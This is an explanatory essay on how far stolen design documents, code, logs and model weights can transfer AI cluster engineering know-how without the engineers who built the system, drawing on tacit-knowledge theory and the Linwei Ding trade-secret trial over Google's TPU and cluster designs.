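# Whether stolen documents and code can transfer AI engineering know-how without its practitioners

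## What engineers know and what can be copied

Know-how is the ability to make a system work, whether or not anyone has written down how. In AI engineering, some of it is recorded in documents and code, which a thief can copy in an afternoon. The rest stays with the people who built the machines and keep them running. How much of this know-how can be copied matters to courts as well as to companies. Witnesses disagreed about it at the trial of Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied Google's design files for AI chips and the systems around them.

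What could a rival company do if it had every design file for an AI cluster, but nobody there had ever met a practitioner? An AI cluster is a machine in which a network and shared software make thousands of AI chips work as one, and a practitioner is someone who has worked on such a system and made it run.

A firm of experienced chip designers will get further with stolen files than a firm of web developers. Economists call a firm's existing ability to understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. But even a very able firm can only use what the files contain.

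### The layers of a cluster

The chip is the bottom layer. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and many other companies buy graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Both do the large amount of arithmetic needed for training, in which a program adjusts a model's numbers step by step to improve the model's output.

Large models need far more computation and memory than one chip has, so many chips have to work together over a network. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a fairly small cluster of 504 Nvidia chips in 63 servers, on which the company Upstage trained a language model with 102 billion parameters. The eight chips in each server exchange data over fast internal links, and a second network connects the servers. All the chips pool their results at every training step, so one slow server holds up all the others.

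A compiler translates a researcher's model code into instructions for a particular chip, and a new chip can be released before the compiler supports it. Upstage's code failed to compile for Nvidia's B200 because Triton, a compiler the code relied on, did not yet support the current version of Nvidia's software.

The scheduler assigns work to machines. If a job needs 60 servers, it must assign all 60 together or none, because 50 servers would sit idle waiting for the other ten. The last part is the operations team, which monitors and repairs the system. Here the team came from five organizations: SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Upstage built the model, Lablup supplied the management software, Nvidia supplied the chips, and VAST Data supplied the storage.

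It took all of them to solve one early problem. Tests on two to four servers had gone well. At 60 servers, training took more than eight hours just to start, when it should have taken minutes. The application's logs showed a late start and nothing else, and each server's storage traffic looked ordinary. Only when the teams put their measurements on a single timeline did they see that the application's large, continuous reads were reaching the storage as a flood of small, scattered ones. They split the data files differently, changed some storage settings, and got the start down to under eight minutes. Each team presumably had a correct description of its own layer. The fault lay in how the layers met, at a scale nobody had tested. (The fix is now public, because the engineers wrote it up.)

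### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded in a form others can read or run, such as a specification or source code. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not written down, or cannot. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi pointed out that he could ride one but could not say how he kept his balance.

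The bicycle is a slightly misleading example for engineering, because it suggests that tacit knowledge is always physical and impossible to put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins separated three kinds in his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of that book, he describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". People could put it into words but have not, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or because it never occurred to them that the other person needed to hear it. Much of what scientists had to learn from one another in his early study of laser-building was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, as with riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master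 baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard is social.

Collins thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but that nobody can foresee a way to spell out the collective kind. He adds that the three usually occur together and feel alike to a learner. Until somebody writes relational knowledge down, people can get it only from someone who has it.

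Relational tacit knowledge is plausibly the largest kind in software and hardware engineering. An engineer knows why a timeout has its value, which test everyone ignores, and which of two similar documents is current, and could easily explain any of these. Somatic skill hardly matters in software. It matters a little in hardware, where technicians handle boards and optical cables, but a rival can hire people with those skills almost anywhere.

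The collective kind is harder to apply to one company's team, because Collins means the knowledge of a society, but something close to it does exist inside firms. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter observed that a company's internal language is a dialect, full of names for particular parts and places, with local meanings even for phrases like "too hot". Engineers write design documents in that dialect. However, a patient employee could compile a glossary, which would make much of this knowledge relational instead.

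*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) argues that much knowledge that could easily be put into words goes unrecorded because writing it down costs more than it seems to be worth. It also suggests that a manual works well when the task is slow enough for the reader to follow instructions, conditions are standard, and the whole breaks into simple parts that relate to each other in simple ways. Chip design and programming meet the first condition reasonably well, since an engineer can stop and read. But the parts of a cluster do not relate to each other in simple ways, as the eight-hour start showed.

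### Organizational routines

No one member of a team holds all the know-how in an organizational routine, which is the team's settled way of doing its work. *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (Cohen and Bacdayan, 1994) defines routines as sequences of actions in which one person's action triggers another's. In Nelson and Winter's account, a firm remembers its routines mainly by carrying them out, and blueprints are only a small part of what it has to remember.

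Anyone could learn from a manual how to handle a routine chip failure during a training run. On the cluster that Lablup describes, Nvidia's driver software usually records a numbered error code, and each code has a standard remedy, which is to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. The job then resumes on 60 of the 63 servers from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. Loading the checkpoint takes about half an hour.

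Other servers slow down without failing, often with no error code, and the rest of the training run slows with them. The operators spotted these servers by comparing the speeds of different runs. They then gave each suspect server a small job so that the scheduler would treat it as busy and pass it over. Across 224 large training sessions in 73 days, three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. One of the three was running a small job of this kind the whole time it was out of large training jobs.

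This habit would not be visible in the scheduler's source code, but an outsider with the logs could find the pattern as Lablup did, by measuring how much of each server's absence overlapped with a small job. The outsider would have to guess the reason, which Lablup knew as one of the organizations running the cluster.

A company can also turn much of a routine into software. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust that checks machines every few seconds, removes a suspect one, activates a spare and restarts training from a checkpoint. If that does not help, the system undoes the latest change to the training code, in case it introduced a bug. When the system can trace a fault only to a group of machines, it removes the whole group, because keeping thousands of chips idle during a search would waste more computing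 time than removing a few healthy servers.

Whoever stole that code would get software that does a good part of the routine work, but people would still have to handle the difficult cases. One chip fault silently corrupted calculations, and engineers needed more than eight hours of offline tests to find the machines responsible. In another case, the software removed six machines and training continued, but it took several days of background testing to establish that two of them had defective chips.

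Nelson and Winter thought their idea of routines best described organizations that turn out visibly the same product for long periods, and that it fit research laboratories poorly. A cluster team does both kinds of work. Replacing failed chips is repetitive, but the training code keeps changing. One ByteDance job on 1,000 chips went through 28 separate runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept adjusting it. A routine learned on last year's code may be of little use to either an employee or a thief.

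### What can be copied

*Design documents* record decisions such as what the chip contains, how the network connects the servers, and which tasks software handles. Someone who has them can skip much of the deliberation and avoid designs that the documents say the original company rejected, but still has to build what they describe. Even a complete chip layout, which specifies every shape the factory has to print, is made for one factory's process and needs rework for another.

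*Source code* is more useful to steal, because a thief with the right hardware can compile and run it as well as read it, and can change it to see what happens. But code depends on other code. ByteRobust's central controller is about 20,000 lines long, and ByteDance built it to use an internal database and scheduler instead of standard ones. A thief who took only the controller would have to find or write substitutes for both before it would run. In the case imagined here, the rival has everything, so it would only have to find the pieces and fit them together.

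*Configuration files and logs* may hold more hard-won knowledge per page than anything else. A configuration file records the settings a team finally chose. When Upstage went from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens (fragments of text) per second, and its engineers recovered the loss by repeated tuning. The final arrangement, six copies of the model on ten servers each, fits on one line. A rival can copy that line and skip the tuning if it has similar chips in similar numbers.

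That condition is serious for a company that builds its own chips from stolen designs, because the company would face bring-up, the stage at which newly built hardware and software first have to work together. *SIGMA* (2025), a report on training with newly introduced AI chips, found that a notable share of disruptions were undefined or unlike those on mature hardware, and that existing alert systems frequently missed them. Copied alert rules would probably miss many of them too.

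*Model weights* are the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished model. Of everything on the list, they are the quickest to put to use. With enough chips and fairly standard software, the holder can run the model and train it further for its own purposes. But the weights do not show how to make the next model. Wan and colleagues describe training as a series of stages in which engineers change the data mixture, the code and the number of machines. Over three months they counted 9,582 deliberate restarts for such changes across ByteDance's training jobs. Nobody can reconstruct that history from the weights, but ByteDance keeps it in a database of code changes. A thief who reached that database would have a much better guide to making the next model than the weights.

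So the rival with all four kinds of file can run the finished model at once and can start building, but it will have difficulty when the copy does not work. Nelson and Winter compare a firm that opens a second plant with a firm that imitates a competitor. The first firm can use its old plant as a template, which its people can inspect when something goes wrong in the new one. The imitator has no template. The holder of stolen files is between the two. It has far more information than a competitor who buys the product and takes it apart, but it has no working original to inspect.

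Polanyi watched a firm in Hungary struggle with an imported machine for blowing light bulbs. It did not produce a single flawless bulb for a whole year, while an identical machine ran well in Germany. This is one anecdote about glass, and Nelson and Winter, who repeat it, do not explain what the Hungarians were missing. A cluster's logs might also be a better substitute for access to the original machine than anything the bulb-makers had. Lablup's cluster recorded about 750 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds, so a rival with such logs could compare its own machine's behaviour with that of a working one, though it would still have to know what to look for. When Lablup searched those records for signs associated with ten chip failures, no single measurement stood out across the different types of failure, and the strongest signals differed even between two similar breakdowns of the same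 server.

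## The Google case: what was taken and what the court decided

While working at Google, Linwei Ding copied its design documents for AI chips and clusters and took leading roles at two start-ups in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, and in August the judge threw out the economic espionage convictions. Both sides had called expert witnesses to testify about what the documents were worth and what someone could build with them.

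### From Google to Zhisuan

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He had finished college in China, taken a master's degree in California and worked at Marvell and Cadence, two American chip-design firms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the later and longer of two lists of charges against him, his job included developing software that made GPUs run efficiently in Google's AI data centres. A reporter for The Wire China (2026) who attended the trial described him as a mid-level engineer who worked on TPUs as well as GPUs, and on the networking that joins chips into clusters.

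He began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. Two of the replies raised doubts about what a Google engineer could do elsewhere. Meituan, a delivery company, thought he had too little experience in GPU research and development. Technical staff at another company pointed out that Google develops most of its infrastructure itself and integrates it closely, so its employees might not adapt well to other firms.

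Ding had been saving text and screenshots from Google's internal documents as notes on his work laptop, and on 21 May 2022 he began uploading them to a personal account. That same month he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up whose plans included software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. In June Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), with a bonus and shares. He accepted, kept his job at Google, and continued uploading confidential material until 2 May 2023.

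The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number of files taken at more than 500, and the superseding indictment put it at more than 1,000. By the trial, the total was over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal document library and would tell Rongshu's software staff about it. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not confidential after a person had left the job. This is only partly right in law. An engineer may take general skill to a new employer, but a trade secret generally remains a trade secret even if somebody has memorized it.

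Ding was spending the winter in China when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By February 2023 he and Yuan had a document called "Plan C". They planned to buy a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100, and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. Their own product would be a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. They asked for five to eight million dollars and met three well-known investment firms in April, but none invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on the implementation to judge whether the plan was feasible.

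Ding left Rongshu late that month. By 30 May he was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and had applied for it to join MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds and coaches start-ups. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time. On 20 November MiraclePlus took a seven percent stake, and four days later Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing. On one slide he told them that fewer than ten people in the world had built, or could build, a computing platform with tens of thousands of cards (boards that carry AI chips), and that he was one of them. The following week he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that referred to the team's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

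Ding resigned on 26 December. Within days Google had heard about the Beijing presentation, found the earlier uploads and cut off his access. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. He was arrested on 6 March, according to *USA v. Ding*, Law360's running summary of the case.

The March 2024 indictment had four counts of trade secret theft, covering design specifications for two versions of the TPU, specifications for Google's GPU systems, and the design of its cluster management software. In February 2025 a grand jury regrouped the material into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each, making fourteen counts. Theft of trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires the defendant to intend or know that the offence will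 benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one.

### The seven categories

Three of the categories concern the TPU, two concern the machines and software that Google built around the GPUs it buys, and two concern a network card. The indictment lists four main parts of a TPU chip. The TensorCore does most of the arithmetic, the SparseCore handles calculations on data that is mostly zeros, and the other two parts connect the chip to its memory and to other TPUs. The network card, which Google calls a SmartNIC, handles networking tasks that a server's main processor would otherwise do.

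The grand jury's one-sentence description of each category indicates what kind of material the category contains, and the grand jury's description of Ding's job indicates how much of that material he would have worked on himself.

| Category | Material | Kind | Within Ding's own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. TPU chip | Instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and implementation details for the chip's four main parts | Specification and implementation detail | Apparently not |
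| 2. TPU systems | Documents on the design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Mostly design document | Apparently not |
| 3. TPU software | Designs for the software that runs a TPU, links it to others and assigns work to groups of them | Design document | Apparently not, but close to his field |
| 4. GPU systems | Documents on the design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | Mostly design document | In part: his software ran on them |
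| 5. GPU software | Designs for the software that links GPUs and assigns work to groups of them | Design document | Yes |
| 6. SmartNIC chip | Design specifications for implementing Google's own chip component on the card | Specification | Apparently not |
| 7. SmartNIC software | Designs for the card's networking software | Design document | Unclear |

The most detailed material describes the TPU chip. An instruction set lists the operations a chip can perform and how a program must encode each one. A capable engineer could use it to write a compiler for the chip or to design another chip that runs the same programs. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) refers to chip blueprints, but none of the seven descriptions mentions the physical layout a factory would need to make the chip.

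Source code, logs and configuration files are also absent from the descriptions. Documents about "performance and operation" may well include some measurements and settings, and a design document can contain code, but nearly everything in the charges is a specification or a design document.

Ding was a GPU practitioner with notes on his own field, but he was closer to an outside reader of the material on TPU hardware. His job gave him permission to see information about that hardware, and according to The Wire China he did some work on TPUs, but nothing in the charges suggests that he designed a TensorCore. Still, his work at two chip-design firms had prepared him well to read the material.

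The files also fit Zhisuan's business plan only loosely. The start-up meant to run Nvidia chips, so it had no immediate use for the internal protocols of a TPU. The designs for GPU software were much closer to what it proposed to sell, but Google had written that software for its own machines and network card. Zhisuan would have had to build equivalents or rework the designs, much as a thief of ByteDance's controller would have to replace the internal database it depends on.

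The TPU files might have become useful later. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, refers to evidence that Ding intended to help two Chinese state-controlled entities, partly by working with them on custom machine-learning chips. A chip designer could learn a good deal from Google's specifications even without copying them.

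### The dispute at trial

The trial opened on 12 January 2026 before Judge Vince Chhabria and lasted eleven days. Much of it concerned the definition of a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) lists three requirements: the information must be secret, its owner must take reasonable measures to protect it, and it must have economic value because it is secret. Under the federal statute, that value can be actual or potential.

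Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents failed on all three points. They told the jury that Google had published some of the technology in patents and had marked things "Confidential" that plainly were not, including a cartoon. Defence lawyer Lora Krsulich also disputed the information's value, comparing it to one piece of a complex puzzle. She said Google's technology was valuable because the company had put billions of dollars into infrastructure, and that knowing what Google did was worth little by itself.

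The comparison works better for one document than for 105. Krsulich had a legal reason to consider them one at a time, because she wanted the government to prove its case for each alleged secret. But somebody trying to rebuild the system would use them together, and they ranged from the instructions inside a chip to the software that assigns work across thousands of chips. Although much would still be missing, the reader would at least know what the whole system looked like.

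A computer science professor from MIT testified for the prosecution in the first week. According to Law360, that day's evidence was meant to show that Google's technology was not public and was extremely valuable. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutor Molly Priedeman summarized the government's expert testimony for the jury in closing arguments. She said it also showed that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years and millions of dollars to build.

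On 27 January the defence called Steve Novak, a principal engineer at Bay2Sierra Silicon Service. Novak had reviewed the 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate all or part of the system in any way. The Wire China reports this conclusion but not his reasoning. Reports differ in emphasis on the documents' value. Miller (2026), in *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*, reports that Novak conceded some of the information would be valuable to competitors, while Law360 reports that the defence expert called its value to them minimal.

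Before the trial, another defence expert, Isaac Pflaum, had similarly concluded that the alleged secrets were not enough to "replicate" or "recreate" Google's systems. Pflaum works on software litigation at the consultancy Quandary Peak Research. Miller (2025) reported in *Expert defends finding that Chinese national didn't steal trade secrets from Google* that prosecutors had asked the judge to exclude his testimony.

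Priedeman's claim and Novak's are mostly compatible, because a set of documents can save years of design work and still leave manufacturing, bring-up and full-scale operation to be done. The experts disagreed about what the documents were worth to a competitor. The prosecution had the stronger argument on that point, because a rival that learns which designs Google chose can avoid some dead ends even if it never builds a copy.

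Novak's claim that no one could replicate even "parts of the system" is harder to accept. Several of the categories consist of software designs, and competent programmers often write software from design documents. The result would not be Google's software, and it might run badly on ten thousand chips. Perhaps Novak meant an exact copy, or meant that the notes and screenshots were too patchy to work from. Either claim would be reasonable, but much narrower than it sounds.

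The defence also argued that the files were hardly secret inside Google, since over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents. The indictment, however, describes access to the trade secrets as restricted to employees whose duties related to them. For the jury, this was a question of whether Google had reasonably protected the files. The fact that so many people could read the documents but only a few could build the system is weak evidence that the builders had know-how beyond the documents, because practically none of the 160,000 had any reason to try.

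Finally, the defence argued that Ding had done nothing with the files. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. The defence described the files as personal notes that Ding kept to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them, but they did show that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023.

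The prosecutors' case for intent rested largely on timing. Priedeman argued that when potential investors asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents. Prosecutors also pointed to a product video he had sent with his MiraclePlus application. They alleged that it showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built, and computer logs recorded a MiraclePlus executive watching it. So Ding may have passed on some knowledge of Google's system in a form that a start-up investor could follow, but a short video would not help anyone build a cluster.

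### Verdict, acquittal and sentence

On 29 January, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts. Jurors told the legal news service MLex that they based their decision on the kind of information he took and how he took it (Miller, 2026, *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*). They did not have to decide which experts were right about replication, because the definition of a trade secret does not mention it.

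Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In an order of 29 June, Chhabria refused both for the theft counts. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) also reports that the judge put off a decision on the espionage counts.

The problem with those counts was timing. The thefts in the indictment ended in April 2023, but the evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that at a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer an intent in April from what Ding did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding might have had the plan from the beginning, and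 that he had committed the offence again by downloading the files in December. Chhabria doubted that moving stolen files to another device was a new theft, and thought that the government had not presented it to the jury as one anyway.

The judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August, but the theft convictions stood. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China had shown any sign of government ties, and that nothing indicated Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. At most, the judge found, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the passage.

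Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* applies the best-known phrase connected with the ruling, "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", to how Ding carried out the theft, as shown by the evidence at trial. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), read it similarly in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, observing that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government. The documents could still be good even if the theft was clumsy.

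Before sentencing, the defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the lawyers relied on Judge Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding had built no product from the documents and seemed unable to get his start-up going.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years in prison for each theft count. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the restitution as nearly $190,000 and the fine as $2,500. Business Today (2026) gives the same prison term and restitution but lists the fine as $25,000.

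Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US imposed the sanctions on 19 October under a 2022 law against foreign companies and individuals involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The targets were Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four investment entities, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The State Department justified the sanctions by saying that Ding had promoted Zhisuan's ability to replicate Google's technology in China, and that MiraclePlus had provided seed money in return for a stake. China's government objected strongly the next day, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

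### Why the case does not settle the question

The convictions establish that Ding stole trade secrets, but a trade secret can be valuable without being enough to build anything. Knowing that a competitor tried a certain kind of network link and gave it up could save a company a year's work, but nobody could build a cluster from that fact. A juror could therefore have believed everything Novak said about replication and still have voted to convict. The August acquittal also leaves open whether the stolen material was enough for replication, because the decision depended on what Ding intended and when.

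Nobody tried to build a replica, either. Zhisuan never got far enough to need the files, so its failure doesn't show that they were of little use. MiraclePlus's standard investment was $300,000. An H100 cost very roughly $30,000 in 2023, so that sum would have bought about ten chips, and ten thousand would have cost some $300 million. A state-owned group in Shanghai had talked of investing ten million yuan, but this would still have left Zhisuan far short of that. With three employees and so little money, the company could hardly have built a large cluster even if Google had given it every document it owned.

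A proper test would give the 105 documents, and enough chips to try out the designs, to a well-funded team of capable engineers who had never worked at Google. The experts at the trial could only predict how such a team would do.

The plan also always included a practitioner, Ding himself. Investors in Beijing heard that he could build these systems, and MiraclePlus credited him in a published write-up with a 10,000-card platform that it claimed Google's own researchers, Anthropic and OpenAI were using. The pitch did not mention the stolen documents. If Zhisuan had succeeded, it would have been hard to tell how much of its success came from the files and how much from Ding.

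It is less clear how good a practitioner Ding was. Prosecutors accused him of lying to investors about his credentials, and one of them, Casey Boome, told the jury that he had wanted more from his career "than his own knowledge or skill could provide". On that theory, Ding took the documents to make up for what he did not know. The defense did little to support his boast. Fondo argued in closing that Ding could not have replicated Google's technology and had not intended to, as Miller (2026) reported in *Fate of Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets*. Both accounts fit an engineer who knew one layer of the system well and had only read about most of the others.

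Yuan did not think one engineer would be enough. In January 2023, when Ding's personal account already held hundreds of Google's documents, Yuan wrote that it was time to build a team and asked which core people Ding could bring in. That December, Google's security staff noticed Ding uploading another 66 files. Some contained information about Google employees, and the staff worried that he was planning to recruit his colleagues.

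## The view that documents and code carry most of the know-how

Some people think an engineering team has already put most of its know-how into code and documents, and that a competent outsider can look up or work out the rest. If so, a rival with all of Google's files might lack very little. Hardly anyone states the view this strongly, but economists and AI security researchers have defended large parts of it. Their case is stronger for software than it would be for a manual craft such as glass-blowing.

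### Code runs for whoever has it

A machine can run source code without a skilled person, whereas written instructions for blowing light bulbs are useful only to someone who can blow them. The code runs the same way for a thief as for its owner. A programmer may need years of experience to write a good scheduler, but people without that experience can run it. Start-ups routinely and legally do this with Linux, an operating system that thousands of programmers have worked on since 1991, and very few Linux users have ever spoken to any of those programmers.

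Code can contain judgement as well as procedure. ByteDance's software applies its engineers' decision to remove a whole group of suspect servers at once, and it would do so for anyone who ran it.

A thief rarely gets all the internal programs that a large company's code depends on. The thief may also lack the training data, and different data will produce a different model. Some gaps are easy to find because the program stops and prints the name of whatever is missing. Problems are harder to diagnose when the program runs on the new hardware but is slow or makes small errors, because no message identifies the cause.

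The argument is strong for self-contained software but much weaker for a company like Google, which builds many of its own tools and chips. It also applies to little of what prosecutors charged Ding with taking, nearly all of which was specifications and design documents.

### Documents written for newcomers

A company with thousands of engineers can't count on a system's author being there to explain it. People resign or change teams, and engineers in another office may need to build on work by colleagues they have never met. Large software companies therefore ask engineers to write design documents for readers who took no part in the design. These documents commonly include a section on the alternatives the team rejected and why.

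The reasons for a design decision may be more useful to a thief than the decision itself. Suppose a document explains that a team rejected a faster network link because it used too much power. A rival with cheap electricity could learn from this that the faster link might suit it better, which it could not learn from the finished design alone.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report for the research organization RAND, that a small research team can keep some AI techniques to itself, but a company has to share many others with engineers and technical staff before anyone can apply them. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, a review of the debate among economists and management scholars, describes the resulting dilemma, in which companies write down what their employees know so as not to lose it, but a competitor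 can then imitate what they wrote.

However, a new employee has help that a thief does not. An employee who gets stuck can ask the document's author, or somebody who used to work near the author, and people who write for colleagues leave things out because they know this. Design documents also go out of date, because engineers usually write them before building the system and often don't correct them when the system changes. A new employee soon learns which documents to ignore, but somebody with 14,000 stolen pages would have to work that out from dates and contradictions. Having the source code as well would help a lot, because the code that runs is by definition current.

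Companies sometimes lose everyone who wrote a system and still keep it running. This is decent evidence for the view, but the people who inherit such a system can usually watch it working, which someone with only stolen documents and code may not be able to do.

### The cost of searching for a design

Much of the effort of designing a chip or a cluster goes into choosing among options, because it can take months to find out whether one of them works. Someone with a file that records the final choice doesn't have to repeat that process. Prosecutors relied on this argument when they told Ding's jury how much design work he could skip.

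Suppose a design involves eight choices with three options each. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 6,561, possible combinations. If only one of them works well and each takes a week to test, a team that tries them in random order will need about 63 years on average, and 126 if it is unlucky. A thief whose document names the right combination can start building at once. Less complete documents also save a great deal:

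| What the document gives the thief | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,561 |
| One bad option to avoid for each choice | 256 |
| The right option for five of the eight choices | 27 |
| The right option for all eight | 1 |

A list of bad options is negative know-how, or knowledge of what someone tried that didn't work. In this example, the list rules out 96 percent of the combinations without giving any of the right answers.

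Lawyers have long taken negative know-how, the knowledge of what does not work, seriously. The American Bar Association's *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes* quotes the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law of 1979, on the value to a competitor of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. The lawyer Maxwell Pritt says it is less clear whether such knowledge can be a trade secret under California and federal law. Ferzacca (2020), in *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, proposes that competitors share their failures by contract, so that each can avoid the others' mistakes. Sharing them would have little point if records of failed research were useless to people who had not done it.

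Real searches need far fewer tests than the example. If the eight choices do not affect one another, a team can settle them one at a time by testing a starting design and then the two other options for each choice, which takes 17 tests instead of 6,561. If the choices affect one another only in pairs, the team needs at most 36 tests. The parts of a cluster interact more than that, as Upstage found when its training job took eight hours to start. But experienced engineers also know what other companies have published, can reject many options in a simulation or on a few machines, and will stop when a design is good enough. A stolen design might save them months or a few years, which is still worth a lot of money.

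The combination that works for Google may also be wrong for a thief with different equipment. And the files may contain too little negative know-how to support the argument. *Severed Knowledge* (2025), an article from the law firm Jones Day, observes that failed experiments can matter as much as successful ones but that companies do not always document them as well. Engineers have to write a document to get a design approved, but they have less reason to write one about a design that failed after months of work.

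How much of an AI model's cost goes on the search for a working recipe is hard to find out. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The hardware also served other purposes and will train later models, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the cost of the search. But somebody with the finished recipe and the data could have skipped most of the experiments and gone almost straight to the final run.

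### Knowledge that is only unwritten, or written elsewhere

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that economists apply the word "tacit" far too widely, often to things that people have already written down or easily could.

They divide knowledge into what people have put into words, what people could put into words but apparently have not, and what nobody can put into words. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting", since nobody can choose whether to write it down and an economist therefore has little to say about it. Most of their argument concerns the second kind, and it depends on the idea of a codebook, which is something like a dictionary: a set of agreed terms and standards that people need to write and read codified knowledge.

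Sometimes a group's knowledge really is unwritten. In other cases a codebook exists, but the members know it so well that they never open it. Cowan and colleagues call this a displaced codebook. *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005) explains how it misleads a visitor, who hears unfamiliar jargon, sees nobody consult a manual, and concludes that the group must share a great deal of tacit knowledge. Scientists in a well-documented field can give this impression, since they may go back to the text only when they disagree or somebody forgets something.

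Cluster operators could easily give the same impression. An engineer who glances at an error number and immediately restarts a server may appear to act on instinct while relying on Nvidia's published list of error codes. If most apparent instinct is of this kind, a thief is in a strong position, because the textbooks are on sale, the manufacturer's manuals are online, and the company's own glossary is probably in the same document library as the designs. On this view, Yuan had good reason to ask Ding about Google's internal library.

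The boundary between tacit knowledge and knowledge that can be recorded can also move. Polanyi observed that people recognize a face without being able to say how. Bartholomaei replies that a witness can now help police build a likeness by choosing among pictures of noses and mouths. The witness still cannot describe the face very well, but another person can use the likeness. AI agents that read and explain stolen code might move the boundary further.

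A weakness of this view is that a thief can copy only what somebody wrote down, however easy the rest would have been to write. Cowan and colleagues, like Nelson and Winter, think that people weigh the effort of recording knowledge against the benefit, so a company's files will have gaps wherever asking a colleague was easier. By their argument, the missing information is mostly ordinary. That helps a rival, because able engineers can often rediscover ordinary information, though doing so takes time.

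Know-how is also hardest to codify in a new field. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* notes that a codebook is particularly hard to maintain before its contents have settled, because each addition can change the meaning of what is already there. Less of the know-how is therefore likely to be written down for a new kind of AI cluster than for a bridge or a diesel engine.

Polanyi would have made a more fundamental objection, that no document is complete in itself because even an exact mathematical theory means nothing without a person who knows how to apply it. He was probably right, but the objection is weaker here than it seems, because a chip designer in Shanghai already knows how to read a chip specification. Its force depends on how much the reader needs to know about Google in particular, which may be rather little for a TPU's instruction set.

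### Claims about weights and claims about methods

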